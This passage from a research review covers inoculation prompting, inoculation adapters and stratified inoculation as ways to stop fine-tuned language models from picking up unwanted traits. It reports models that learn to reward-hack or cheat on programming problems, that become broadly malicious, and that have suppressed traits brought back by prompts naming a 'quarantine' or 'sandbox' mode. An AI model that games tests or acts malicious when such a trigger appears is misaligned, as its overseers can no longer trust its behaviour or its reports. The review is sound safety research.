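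However, the basic version preserves less of the wanted trait than an inoculation prompt does. The researchers tried to recover some of it with gates, small trainable functions that reduce the inoculation adapter's strength for each token. One gated version preserved more of the wanted trait but had a few weak triggers. Another, which also weakened the task adapter wherever the inoculation adapter was strong, preserved about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning. It had clear triggers in two of the three experiments, though they were weaker than those left by inoculation prompts. So removing the inoculation adapter at the end isn't enough, and how the two adapters interact during training also matters.

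The researchers also tested whether any frozen adapter would work. One with random weights had almost no effect. Another, which carried an unrelated trait, reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, but it reduced the unwanted one much less than the proper adapter did. This is the pattern to expect if Riché and Warncke's objection is right, although here the change was to the weights instead of the prompt.

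Adapters also work when the original model isn't capable of the trait. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on French answers encoded in a letter-shifting cipher. They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. An instruction to use the cipher didn't work as inoculation because the model couldn't follow it. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French words.

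Averaged over nine experiments, the three versions of the method offered better combinations of suppression and retention than inoculation prompts. But the margins of error were wide, and results varied a lot between experiments. The method also requires a developer to collect examples of the unwanted trait and train an extra adapter, whereas an inoculation prompt only requires writing one sentence.

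### Adding clean examples under ordinary prompts

When every training example carries the instruction, the data doesn't show the model how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* fills this gap with stratified inoculation, which adds a few clean examples that show the wanted trait but not the unwanted one.

The researchers tested it on six pairs of traits, using five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each training run used about 5,000 examples, counting repeats. Only 250 distinct examples, equal to 5% of that total, were clean, but each was repeated about five times, so clean examples made up 25% of the run. The other 75% contained both traits and carried the usual inoculation instruction.

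The clean examples had four kinds of system prompt, in roughly equal numbers. Some were neutral, such as "Be helpful." Some were irrelevant statements, for instance about how long honey keeps. Others asked for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and the rest quoted the inoculation instruction and told the model not to follow it. This last kind gave the model direct examples of prompts that contained an instruction's words without calling for the behaviour.

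The researchers measured leakage as the average score for the unwanted trait (0 to 100) under six kinds of prompt that don't request it, much the same kinds as in *Inoculation Adapters*. They measured the wanted trait under the standard assistant prompt. In the table, "standard" means inoculating every example, with the same 5% of clean examples but no repetition. "Clean data only" means ordinary fine-tuning on a full-sized dataset with no bad examples.

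| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Leakage, standard | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, clean data only | Wanted trait, standard | Wanted trait, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| French / capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
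| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Stratified inoculation reduced leakage in all six experiments, from an average of 53 to 22, compared with 16 for clean data. Some of the remaining leakage doesn't come from training on bad examples, since the untrained model already scored 27.8 for sycophancy under the standard assistant prompt. The clear exception was financial advice, where leakage was still about seven times as high as with clean data and, unlike in the other experiments, the wanted trait became weaker than with standard inoculation.

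The method also reduced broader misalignment. After training on harmful financial advice, 12.6% of coherent answers to unrelated questions were harmful, compared with 28.5% after standard inoculation. The figures were 2.1% and 11.0% for sports advice, and 10.6% and 29.3% for medical advice. The questions came from Betley and colleagues, and the models answered them under the standard assistant prompt. The researchers measured leakage with a limited set of prompts and did not search systematically for more effective ones, so the worst leakage could be higher.

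The trait mostly appeared under the standard assistant prompt too, which a hidden trigger would not explain. In five of the six experiments, the leakage score was within five points of the score under that prompt. Only capitals were much more common under the varied prompts (31.1) than under the standard one (11.5). In the three experiments with harmful advice, inoculation had not worked very well. Tan and colleagues had suggested that their models kept narrow habits, such as writing insecure code, because they were instructed to be malicious instead. Here the instructions named the narrow habit, and much of it still remained. A likelier reason is that the instructions were weak, because *Inoculation Adapters* used the same three sentences on the same models and found that they often failed to elicit the bad advice before training.

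### Which part of the method matters

The researchers also varied the prompts on the clean examples without repeating any of them. Average leakage was 53 when those examples carried the inoculation instruction, 43 with a single neutral prompt, and 35 with varied prompts. Repeating the clean examples brought it down to 22. For poetic style, however, a single neutral prompt raised leakage from 19.8 to 29.8. In a separate comparison, repeating the clean examples while keeping the inoculation instruction on all of them also reduced leakage, but less than the full method did.

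A simpler alternative is to discard the bad examples and train only on the 250 clean ones. The researchers repeated these 20 times to match the usual amount of training. On a scale where 100% is the result of a full clean dataset, the models kept 91% of the wanted trait, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation. But training on the clean examples alone produced less leakage, 5% of the level after ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples, compared with 12% for stratified inoculation. So for most of these traits, keeping the bad examples only modestly improved what the model learned. The simpler method did fail badly on financial advice, where the researchers had to discard 287 of 600 answers as garbled or otherwise unusable.

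### The cost of mislabelling

Stratified inoculation requires someone to decide which examples are clean. The researchers tested the two possible mistakes by swapping answers at random while leaving the prompts unchanged. The table shows average leakage across the six experiments.

| Error rate | Bad examples treated as clean | Clean examples treated as bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
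| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

Treating a bad example as clean does far more harm than inoculating a clean one. The bad example then shows the model misbehaving under an ordinary prompt. A 5% rate of this error affected about 60 of the 5,000 training positions and raised leakage by seven points. At 50%, leakage was higher than with standard inoculation. Inoculating clean examples made almost no difference, even though a 5% error rate affected about 188 positions. Inoculation is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

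Real mistakes could be worse than these random ones. For example, a classifier might consistently miss the subtlest bad advice, which would then appear in training only under ordinary prompts.

### What the original instruction still does

Even when leakage is low, the training instruction usually still elicits the trait. After stratified inoculation against capitals, the trait was tied more to the instruction's wording than to the request it expressed. The model's answers were 91% capitals under the exact instruction, but only 14% under other prompts that asked for the same thing.

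*Don't Inoculate Everything* tests two ways to restrict this access. One is to put clean answers after some of the inoculation instructions too. As the share of clean answers rose to half, the unwanted trait under the instruction fell roughly in proportion, but a substantial amount remained. The wanted trait stayed strong.

The other approach is to make the instruction apply only when a password is present, and to include clean examples with wrong passwords. In all six experiments, the unwanted trait was much weaker with a wrong password, with no password, or with the right password but no instruction. A company that runs the model on its own servers could then delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model.

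## Why do some frames work in training while others fail?

The best-supported explanation is that a frame works when it already makes the model likely to give the training response, so training has little to change. Instructions to pretend or misbehave usually have this effect, whereas warnings that a document is false usually don't. But this explanation is incomplete, because a request for insecure code can keep a model from becoming malicious even though the model still learns to write insecure code. What a response implies about the assistant's character therefore seems to matter too. The evidence is weaker for the suggestions that labels are too short to matter and that learning a claim without its label is easier or more stable.

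### A toy model

A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows why the type of frame could matter so much. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular experiment. Let $p$ be the probability that a model shows some behaviour, and let the logit (the natural logarithm of the odds) be

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3 + w + v$$

Here $w$ applies in every context and $v$ only when the frame is present. Both start at 0, so the model initially shows the behaviour about 5% of the time. Every training example contains the behaviour, and training stops when $p$ reaches 95% on the training prompts. This corresponds to a logit of about 2.94, so $w$ and $v$ must add up to about 5.94. When the frame is present, each training step raises both by the same amount.

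| Training examples | Final $w$ | Behaviour at test, without the frame |
|---|---|---|
| No frame | 5.94 | 95% |
| A frame that doesn't elicit the behaviour | 2.97 | 49% |
| A frame that already elicits it ($v$ starts at 5) | 0.47 | 7% |
| A frame, plus clean examples without it | near 0 | 5% |

The eliciting frame makes the behaviour 88% likely before training begins, so training has to add only 0.94 to the logit, and half of that goes into $w$. Clean examples show the model behaving well without the frame, so any increase in $w$ raises the loss on them, and the learning has to happen in $v$ instead.

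The equal split overstates how well frames work when they don't elicit the behaviour. In practice, a meaningless string and a placebo instruction failed to prevent emergent misalignment, and disclaimers left most false beliefs intact. If $w$ instead receives four-fifths of the learning, the frame that doesn't elicit the behaviour leaves it at 85% at test, but the eliciting frame still brings it down to 10%. An eliciting frame therefore works well even if the model ties little of what it learns to the frame.

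Longer training is a bigger problem. With the equal split, training to 99% instead of 95% raises the result for the eliciting frame from 7% to 15%, and training to 99.9% raises it to 37%. There are preliminary signs that inoculation also weakens over more training steps. Wichers and colleagues suspect this happens because training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction, but the effect appears in the toy model even though the instruction keeps its full strength there.

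### Does the prompt leave less to learn?

Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation instruction narrows the gap between what the model already does and what the training data shows. This reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a formal version for training that rewards preferred responses while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. If the reward combines several independent concepts, such as helpfulness and cheerfulness, the best possible model satisfies

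$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi^*$ are the probabilities of response $y$ to prompt $x$ before and after training, $c_i$ scores how strongly the response expresses concept $i$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $K$ doesn't depend on the response. Suppose the reward favours cheerful answers by adding 2 to their log-probability. If an instruction to be cheerful already adds 2, training doesn't make the model any more cheerful and teaches it only the other concepts.

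The same reasoning suggests that methods without any instruction should work too. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by teaching Llama 3.1 8B unwanted traits, including formality and overconfidence, through altered examples for 5% of the training prompts. They then tried four remedies:

- an inoculation instruction that asks for the trait;
- activation steering towards the trait during training;
- a reward with the trait's score subtracted;
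- removing the tokens that best express the trait from the training data.

All four methods reduced the traits, although removing tokens was less reliable for traits that affect a whole response. Subtracting a score from the reward doesn't give the model a role to play or a sentence to interpret, so preventing a trait requires neither. Inoculation adapters support the same conclusion because they supply the trait through weights instead of words.

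Several earlier results also fit. Instructions that elicit a trait more strongly usually inoculate better, and a true statement about restaurant reviews worked as well as a command. The name "Alice" kept German from spreading to Bob only after the model had learned that Alice speaks German, so attributing the training data to a named character isn't enough by itself.

Making the training text predictable isn't always enough. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer summarised the false claims, which should have helped the model predict them, but it worked less well than a preamble that combined a summary with an instruction to pretend.

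Some instructions were exceptions in the other direction, inoculating Qwen2-7B against cheating even though they hadn't elicited any before fine-tuning. This may be because the model learned to follow them early in fine-tuning, but that wouldn't explain why an instruction to hate owls prevented a preference for owls.

### Wichers and colleagues' mathematical model

Wichers and colleagues turn the idea of having less to learn into a formula for how strongly a trait will appear after training. Let $T(M, C)$ be the strength of a trait in model $M$ under prompt $C$. The original model is $M_0$, and $M_s$ is the model after training with instruction $s$. $C_0$ is an ordinary prompt, and $C_s$ is the same prompt with the instruction added. They define

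$$k = \frac{T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0)}{T(M_s, C_s) - T(M_0, C_s)}$$

$k$ compares how much training changes the trait under the ordinary prompt with how much it changes the trait under the training prompt. It is 1 if the whole change remains when the instruction is removed, and 0 if none of it does.

They also assume that training succeeds completely, so that under the training prompt the trait reaches $T^*$, the level that best fits the training signal. Rearranging the definition then gives

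$$T(M_s, C_0) = T(M_0, C_0) + k\,[\,T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\,]$$

For example, suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for sycophancy, and the training responses score 90. With no instruction, training raises the model's score to 90. An instruction that raises the original model's score to 70 leaves 20 points to learn. If $k$ is 1, the finished model scores 30 under the ordinary prompt. An instruction that raises the original model's score to 95 brings the final score down to 5, lower than before training. An instruction that lowers it to 0 leaves 90 points to learn, and the final score is 100. So the formula predicts that telling a model not to misbehave, while training it on misbehaviour, can make it misbehave more than training it with no instruction.

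The formula also covers wanted traits. If $k$ is 1, an instruction preserves a wanted trait fully as long as it doesn't elicit that trait. If $k$ is small, much of the gain from training doesn't carry over to the ordinary prompt. Suppose training is meant to raise a model's accuracy from 20 to 80, and the instruction doesn't affect accuracy. With $k$ at 0.5, accuracy reaches only 50 under the ordinary prompt. To reach 80, the instruction would have to lower the original model's accuracy to −40, which is impossible. Riché and Warncke warn that changing the prompt between training and use can cause this loss of wanted traits.

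Wichers and colleagues tested the formula by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on responses that combined two traits. They trained on half of 3,372 user requests and evaluated on the other half. In one experiment, the training responses were playful and brief, and the instruction asked for brevity. The model learned almost all the playfulness that ordinary training would have taught it, but almost none of the brevity.

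In another experiment, they wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness, so they tried to inoculate it against playfulness by asking for playful responses during training. The instruction prevented the model from learning either trait. Playful responses also tend to be empathetic, so asking for playfulness left less empathy to learn. Bhalla and colleagues' equation assumes that the concepts are independent, so it may not hold for traits that tend to occur together.

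The researchers then measured eight traits in four combinations of training data and instruction, giving 32 estimates of $k$. These were consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower when training had a large effect, so the model had tied little of what it learned to the instruction. The toy model's equal split corresponds to a $k$ of 0.5, at least when we measure the behaviour by its logit, so the toy model would have overestimated how much of the learning disappears when the instruction is removed.

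Wichers and colleagues describe their model as a sketch that will not predict every case accurately, and they don't claim it accounts for every effect a prompt can have. They say its strongest assumption is that $k$ is roughly constant, and note that $k$ depends on the scale used to measure the trait. The formula also doesn't explain what determines $k$. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, $k$ was near 0 for the language model that tied French to an instruction about capitals, because the examples without that instruction contained no French.

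### The persona selection model

A response can also change what a model treats as the assistant's character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In their account, later training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. The authors, who work at Anthropic, credit the general idea to earlier writers.

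The formal statement of the persona selection model has four parts:

1. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas, which includes different hypotheses about what the Assistant is like.
2. Each later training example acts as evidence. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that response become more likely, and those under which it would not become less likely.
3. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can affect which version of the Assistant appears.
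4. The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the AI system behaves.

Bayes' rule shows how a request could prevent emergent misalignment. The following figures are made up. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to it being helpful. A malicious assistant would add an unrequested security flaw half the time, and a helpful one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability of malice rises to

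$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34$$

After a second independent example, the probability of malice is about 96%. But if the user asks for a flawed program and both kinds of assistant comply 90% of the time, the example is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play. Unlike praise for real bullying, praise for the performance encourages the child to act rather than to bully.

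Personas explain the classroom results better than predictability does. The request for insecure code mainly prevented malice. If predictability were the explanation, the request should mainly have stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, because it makes that code more predictable. Personas can also explain why an instruction to be malicious worked on the unpopular tastes, if the model associates odd tastes with ill intent.

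Other results fit less well. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and then answered in German when told to be Pangolin. Statements about an assistant can therefore change how a model plays it. But Jose and Stastny's documents, which portrayed reward hacking as compatible with good character, did not protect against misalignment. The model may not have applied them to its own unreported cheating, however.

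The persona selection model also explains little about disclaimers on documents, because its predictions concern the Assistant's character, and a newspaper article about Ed Sheeran isn't something the Assistant says. An extension could treat the instruction to pretend as a role and the article as evidence of a knowledgeable writer, but that goes beyond what Marks and colleagues claim.

### What would count against the persona selection model?

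Marks and colleagues would count it as evidence against their view if AI assistants behaved very differently from any human, fictional character or other persona in their training data. To show why this is hard to judge, they give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50 °C. The writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Neither would show that the writer had stopped portraying a character. But if the number were part of a coded message to readers, the line would serve a purpose unrelated to the character.

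They apply this reasoning to strange errors, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They think the model is probably trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do it well. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a critic would have to show that an odd response isn't just a poor portrayal.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the strictest version of their view, in which the finished model only predicts text and the Assistant's preferences appear only in the Assistant's replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that assigned a task by coin toss. Heads meant a probability question, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it systematically favoured the task it preferred, while the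 pretrained model it came from usually gave each side about 50%. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may also affect other text the model writes, though they also consider that the model itself may have acquired preferences.

Proponents of the persona theory leave open how completely personas explain an AI system's behaviour, and expect that much more reinforcement learning could make the theory less useful. A sharper test of the theory for training frames would compare prompts that imply the same thing about the assistant but differ in how predictable they make the response. If personas explain the effect of frames, these prompts should have similar effects on broad misalignment. The large difference between the effects of "You are malicious" and "You are evil" is already mild evidence against that prediction, because both words describe nearly the same character.

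### Are labels too short to matter?

Penman asks whether models may neglect a label because it makes up so few of a document's tokens. The loss adds up over every token, so a page that asserts a claim in hundreds of words gives the model far more training on the claim than on the label.

Length alone can't explain the difference between labels and inoculation instructions. One warning Penman quotes is 66 words long, and the documents had warnings at both ends, yet the five-word instruction "You always speak in Spanish" worked much better against Spanish. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer worked no better on plausible claims than their short one, and Korbak and colleagues' pretraining tags were effective even though each was a single token.

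A label could still have too small an effect on the model's activations, like the fictional frame in the earlier calculation about a vaccine thriller. The size of the effect depends on how the model represents the label, not on how many words the label contains. Researchers could test Penman's suggestion directly by varying the label's length and how often it appears while keeping its meaning and the claim fixed.

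### Is it easier to learn the claim without the label?

Two rules fit a set of labelled documents equally well. The model can learn that Sheeran won the race, or it can learn that documents with a certain warning describe him as the winner. The second rule requires the model to learn the claim and also restrict where it applies. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found an unstable solution that takes the label into account. In their experiments, according to Penman, further fine-tuning eventually moved the model away from it. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that models may generalise behaviour broadly by default because the broad solution is more stable.

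In Penman's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce a model that follows the frame, but Goggles and in-context distillation did. The model's weights don't have to change much to achieve this, since Goggles still worked when Penman capped the size of its weight changes.

Penman's long runs don't show whether the solution is stable, because Goggles was active throughout. A better test would first teach the model the frame, then remove Goggles and continue training on the same labelled documents. If belief returned even though the loss on those documents was already low, that would be good evidence of instability.

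Even then, we would need to explain why the broad solution is easier and more stable. One likely reason is that the model doesn't need the warning label to fit the training data. If every document about the race names Sheeran as the winner, the model can predict the winner equally well whether or not it uses the label.

### Learning a behaviour and generalising it

A frame can affect how well a model learns a behaviour, how widely it applies the behaviour, or both. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models wrote insecure code by default but did not become broadly malicious. Wichers and colleagues found that training a model with instructions to praise the user reduced its praise but not its agreement with wrong answers. A frame seems to limit mainly the trait it accounts for, so a developer who wants to block two traits may need to request both in the training instructions.

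Low scores under an ordinary prompt could also mean either that the model learned little of the trait or that it learned to show the trait mainly when given the instruction. Wichers and colleagues provide some evidence on which explanation is right by asking the trained models to misbehave. If inoculation had tied the trait to the request, inoculated models should misbehave more when asked than models with ordinary fine-tuning.

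Two of the six inoculated models showed the trait more than their ordinary counterparts when asked for it. Qwen2.5-7B cheated more on programming problems, though this result comes from single training runs, and the restaurant-review model relied more on ambience. The sycophancy model and two other programming models showed no significant difference, and the forum model was less abusive when asked to be mean. Inoculation therefore often works by reducing what the model learns, but sometimes it also ties the trait to the instruction.

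Research on leakage supports the second possibility. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky advice, using system prompts that contained an invented token associated with quarantine. Afterwards, misbehaviour returned when a prompt described the assistant as being in a mode such as "quarantine" or "sandbox", even without the token. These prompts had made no difference before the fine-tuning, so the association must have formed or strengthened during training, like an increase in $v$ in the toy model.

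*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines which prompts bring a trait back. Just before the model began its response, the most effective prompts produced activations similar to those under the original training prompt. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. It may explain why a prompt that looks harmless to a person can bring back a trait. But the evidence is only correlational and comes from two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5.

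### Does fine-tuning give a misleading picture of pretraining?

Narrow fine-tuning probably exaggerates how easily a model would learn labelled falsehoods in pretraining, at least on subjects where accurate writing is common. In the disclaimer experiments, almost every training document about a subject asserted the false claim. Slocum et al. and Penman mixed in ordinary text, but it was a general sample that presumably contained few accurate accounts of baking temperatures or the Olympic final. In pretraining, a page that debunks a rumour about vaccines appears alongside many unlabelled pages that describe vaccines correctly.

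Those accurate pages would act like the clean examples in the toy model. They make the label useful because the model can predict the text better by distinguishing labelled documents from unlabelled ones. If the toy model trains fully on both, its answers without the label match the unlabelled text, so if 20% of the unlabelled passages repeat the rumour, the model would repeat it 20% of the time, however many labelled copies it had seen. The label would then help most on widely discussed subjects and least on obscure ones, such as Penman's fictional dentist.

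Some existing results suggest this. *Don't Inoculate Everything* reduced leakage by pairing copies of the same clean answer with different prompts, so the model had little reason to tie good behaviour to any one prompt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned to discount an unreliable tag when other training data contradicted the tagged statements. For medical claims, the share of documents that supported a claim predicted two models' answers better than the number of supporting documents did.

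But the accurate text probably has to appear in the same stage of training as the false claims. Llama's pretraining data presumably stated many times that cakes bake at 350 °F, yet fine-tuning taught it 450 °F. Timing also mattered in Tice and colleagues' work, where documents about misaligned AI had a more lasting effect when they came near the end of pretraining. Even so, contradicting a statement in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will reject it, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model still absorbed some of the statements that its data contradicted.

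An experiment could settle much of this by training models on the same false documents, with and without labels, while varying the number of unlabelled true accounts. True accounts should reduce belief in the false claims in either case by outnumbering the false documents. If they also lead the model to use the labels, belief should fall faster when the false documents are labelled.

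## How do human readers separate depicted views from their own?

People usually know, as they read, whether a text asserts a claim, puts it in a story or labels it false. They are worse at connecting that information with the claim later. In experiments, statements labelled false influence people's decisions, people later repeat false facts from stories, and retracted reports continue to affect their conclusions. However, labels and corrections often help, and refuting a claim doesn't usually make people believe it. People therefore make some of the same mistakes as models trained on labelled falsehoods, though the experiments differ so much that it's hard to tell whether people or models do worse.

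### Does understanding a claim mean accepting it?

Psychologists disagree about whether people can understand a claim without believing it, and they trace the dispute to René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza. On the Cartesian view, a person first understands a claim and then decides whether to accept it, while on the Spinozan view, understanding a claim includes accepting it, and rejecting it takes a second, effortful step. If Spinoza was right, readers at first believe even the claims that a text quotes or refutes.

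The two views predict different effects of distraction. If rejection is a separate step, an interruption should make people remember false claims as true, but not true claims as false. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) tested this in an experiment presented to participants as a study of language learning. Participants saw statements about Hopi vocabulary, such as "A tica is a fox", for eight seconds each. The word "true" or "false" then appeared, and on some trials a tone also sounded, which participants had to respond to as quickly as possible. The table shows how often they later recalled the label correctly.

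| Label | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True | 55% | 58% |
| False | 55% | 35% |

The interruption lowered recall of the "false" labels by 20 percentage points but did not affect recall of the "true" labels, as the Spinozan view predicts.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, then tested whether labelled falsehoods affect decisions. Participants played a trial judge and read two crime reports that crawled across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime worse in one report, for instance by adding that the robber had a gun (an example from Marsh and Yang's 2017 account of the study), and less serious in the other. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. All participants then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years. The averages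 below come from an online essay about the research, *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?*.

| Participants | False statements made the crime worse | False statements made it less serious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |
| Not distracted | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |

Distracted participants treated the red statements almost as if they were evidence, while those who could concentrate mostly ignored them. In a third experiment, where participants judged how much they liked a college student, time pressure had the same effect as distraction.

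### The case against automatic acceptance

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) argued that the Hopi statements were a special case. Learning that a tica isn't a fox tells a reader almost nothing about what a tica is, so the reader has little to store except the original claim and a note that it is false. An interruption can easily prevent the note from being stored. But learning that George doesn't own a television suggests something about him, perhaps that he is bookish, and the reader can remember that instead.

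In their first experiment, 20 students saw photographs of people, each with a statement and a label saying whether it was true of that person. A pretest had sorted the 48 statements by how informative they would be if false. "This person owns a television" would be very informative if false, while "this person drinks tea for breakfast" would tell you very little. On some trials, the students then had to classify a tone as high or low.

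For statements that revealed little when false, Hasson and colleagues got the same result as the Hopi study. For statements that revealed a lot when false, interruption didn't affect memory for falsity, and the students remembered true and false labels about equally well. With only 20 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect on these statements, so it is better evidence that interruption affects the two kinds of statement differently than that it has no effect on the second kind.

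In the second experiment, sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best". On half the trials, they were told whether the statement was true when they read it, and on the others only after a test. In the test, a string of letters appeared for a quarter of a second, and the student had to decide whether it was an English word. People recognise a word faster when they have just been thinking about something related, so "optimist" should be easier to recognise after a statement they accept.

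Students took an average of 626 milliseconds to recognise related words after a true statement, 698 after a statement not yet labelled true or false, and 721 after a false one. On the Spinozan view, people accept a statement until they learn that it is false, so the unlabelled statements should have helped as much as the true ones, but they didn't. However, the experiment measured how readily a related idea came to mind, which isn't quite belief. It also had no comparison with unrelated statements, so it can't show whether the unlabelled ones helped a little.

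Part of the disagreement is about what to call a belief. *Biased by our imaginings* describes a strong version of the Spinozan view, held by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, on which reading the words "dogs are made of paper" causes you to believe them, though you probably stop believing them soon afterward. The paper objects that calling something a belief explains less if the word no longer has its usual meaning. A belief that lasts for a fraction of a second also has little in common with endorsement in a language model.

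### Remembering the label and guessing it

Someone who remembers a false claim as true may have forgotten that it was labeled false and guessed. Nadarevic and Bell (2024) point out in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* that the share of labels people recall correctly depends on memory for the claim, memory for the label and several kinds of guessing.

A simplified version of their statistical model shows why this matters. Suppose that a person recognises a claim and remembers its label with probability $d$. Otherwise the person guesses, choosing "true" with probability $a$. The probabilities of the two mistakes are

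$$P(\text{false claim called true}) = (1-d)\,a$$

$$P(\text{true claim called false}) = (1-d)(1-a)$$

If $d$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.7, the person calls 28% of the false claims true but only 12% of the true claims false. This makes the person seem worse at remembering that a claim is false, although they remember both labels equally well.

Nadarevic and Bell showed 208 people 60 advertising claims about invented brands, such as "Gaton jam consists of fruits cooked directly without additives". A green badge marked a claim as true, a red badge marked it as false, and 12 claims had no badge because nobody had checked them. For one group, 36 of the claims were true and 12 false, and for the other group it was the reverse. Participants then saw these claims mixed with 30 new ones and had to say which they had seen before and with which badge. The table gives the researchers' estimates, corrected for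 guessing.

| Group | Recognised true claims | Recognised false claims | Remembered "true" label | Remembered "false" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly true claims | 53% | 64% | 62% | 66% |
| Mostly false claims | 55% | 47% | 61% | 57% |

The last two columns cover only claims that people recognised. Memory for the two labels did not differ significantly in either group. On the Spinozan view, people mark only false claims in memory. They should therefore have had trouble telling true claims from unchecked ones, and should have remembered the "true" label less well than the "false" one. Nadarevic and Bell preregistered these predictions and conclude that their results support the Cartesian view. But they planned the study to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, so one label could still have a small advantage. They also told people to memorise the information and did not distract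 them.

A person who forgets that a claim was false and guesses that it was true still ends up with the wrong answer, so for anyone worried about misinformation, the source of the error may matter less than the error itself. But if guessing can explain the error, we can't conclude from it that the person believed the claim from the start.

### Labelled falsehoods in a coherent story

Lists of unrelated statements may make labels look more effective than they are in ordinary reading. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, returned to the crime reports, which present true and false statements as one story. They also tested whether the false statements influence people who aren't distracted, which Gilbert and colleagues had often not examined.

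In the first experiment, 74 students listened to two crime reports in French. A man read the true statements and a woman read the seven false ones, or the other way round. The researchers told the students which speaker was giving false information. Half the students also had to count every form of the verb *avoir* ("to have"). All the students then judged, among other things, how dangerous the criminals were and how long they should spend in prison.

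The false statements affected these judgments whether or not the students were counting verbs. Psychologists often express such an effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

The gap between the two criminals was 0.57 for students who could concentrate and 0.48 for those who were counting, which was not a significant difference. Students also mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse. The researchers had reminded them which speaker was truthful before the memory test, so the students must have been unsure who had said what.

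The second experiment was closer to the 1993 study. Forty-three students read the reports on a screen, with true statements in green and false ones in red. The effect on their judgments was larger, at 1.00 without distraction and 1.35 with it. Again, the two groups didn't differ significantly, but the lack of a difference is less convincing here because the distracted students responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials. They may have neglected the digit task to concentrate on reading, although the task did make their memory worse overall.

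Pantazi and colleagues considered whether their students had a general tendency to answer "true". In the first experiment, students called new statements false more often than true, which counts against this. But people may guess "true" when a statement feels familiar and "false" when it doesn't, and Nadarevic and Bell's full model has separate guessing rates for the two cases. Pantazi and colleagues themselves suggest that familiarity made the old false statements seem true.

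In later experiments in the paper, the bias persisted when the reports contained equal numbers of true and false statements, so it didn't depend on true ones being more common. The bias was weaker when the same kind of material appeared as a list, which may be why studies of lists and studies of stories have reached such different conclusions. In a story, each statement helps the reader make sense of the others, so it's hard to remove one without disturbing the rest.

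Misremembering false statements as true doesn't fully explain their effect on judgment. Students who made more of these errors were more influenced by the false statements, but the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.30, so the errors accounted for about 13% and 9% of the variation between students. Some students may have remembered that a detail was false and still formed a worse impression of the robber.

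### Source monitoring

Source monitoring is how people work out where something they remember came from. According to Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), people normally judge the source from the details that come back with the memory, such as a voice, a picture or a feeling of having imagined the scene, and from how plausible the content seems. They don't usually look up a stored label such as "novel" or "newspaper".

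A reader of a thriller in which a swindler claims that vaccines alter your DNA could get the source of that claim wrong in several ways. She might never have noticed who was speaking. She might have noticed but later remembered only the claim, not the swindler. Or she might remember too little to be sure and decide that a claim about DNA probably came from a science magazine. In each case, she understood the sentence when she read it but failed to connect it to its source.

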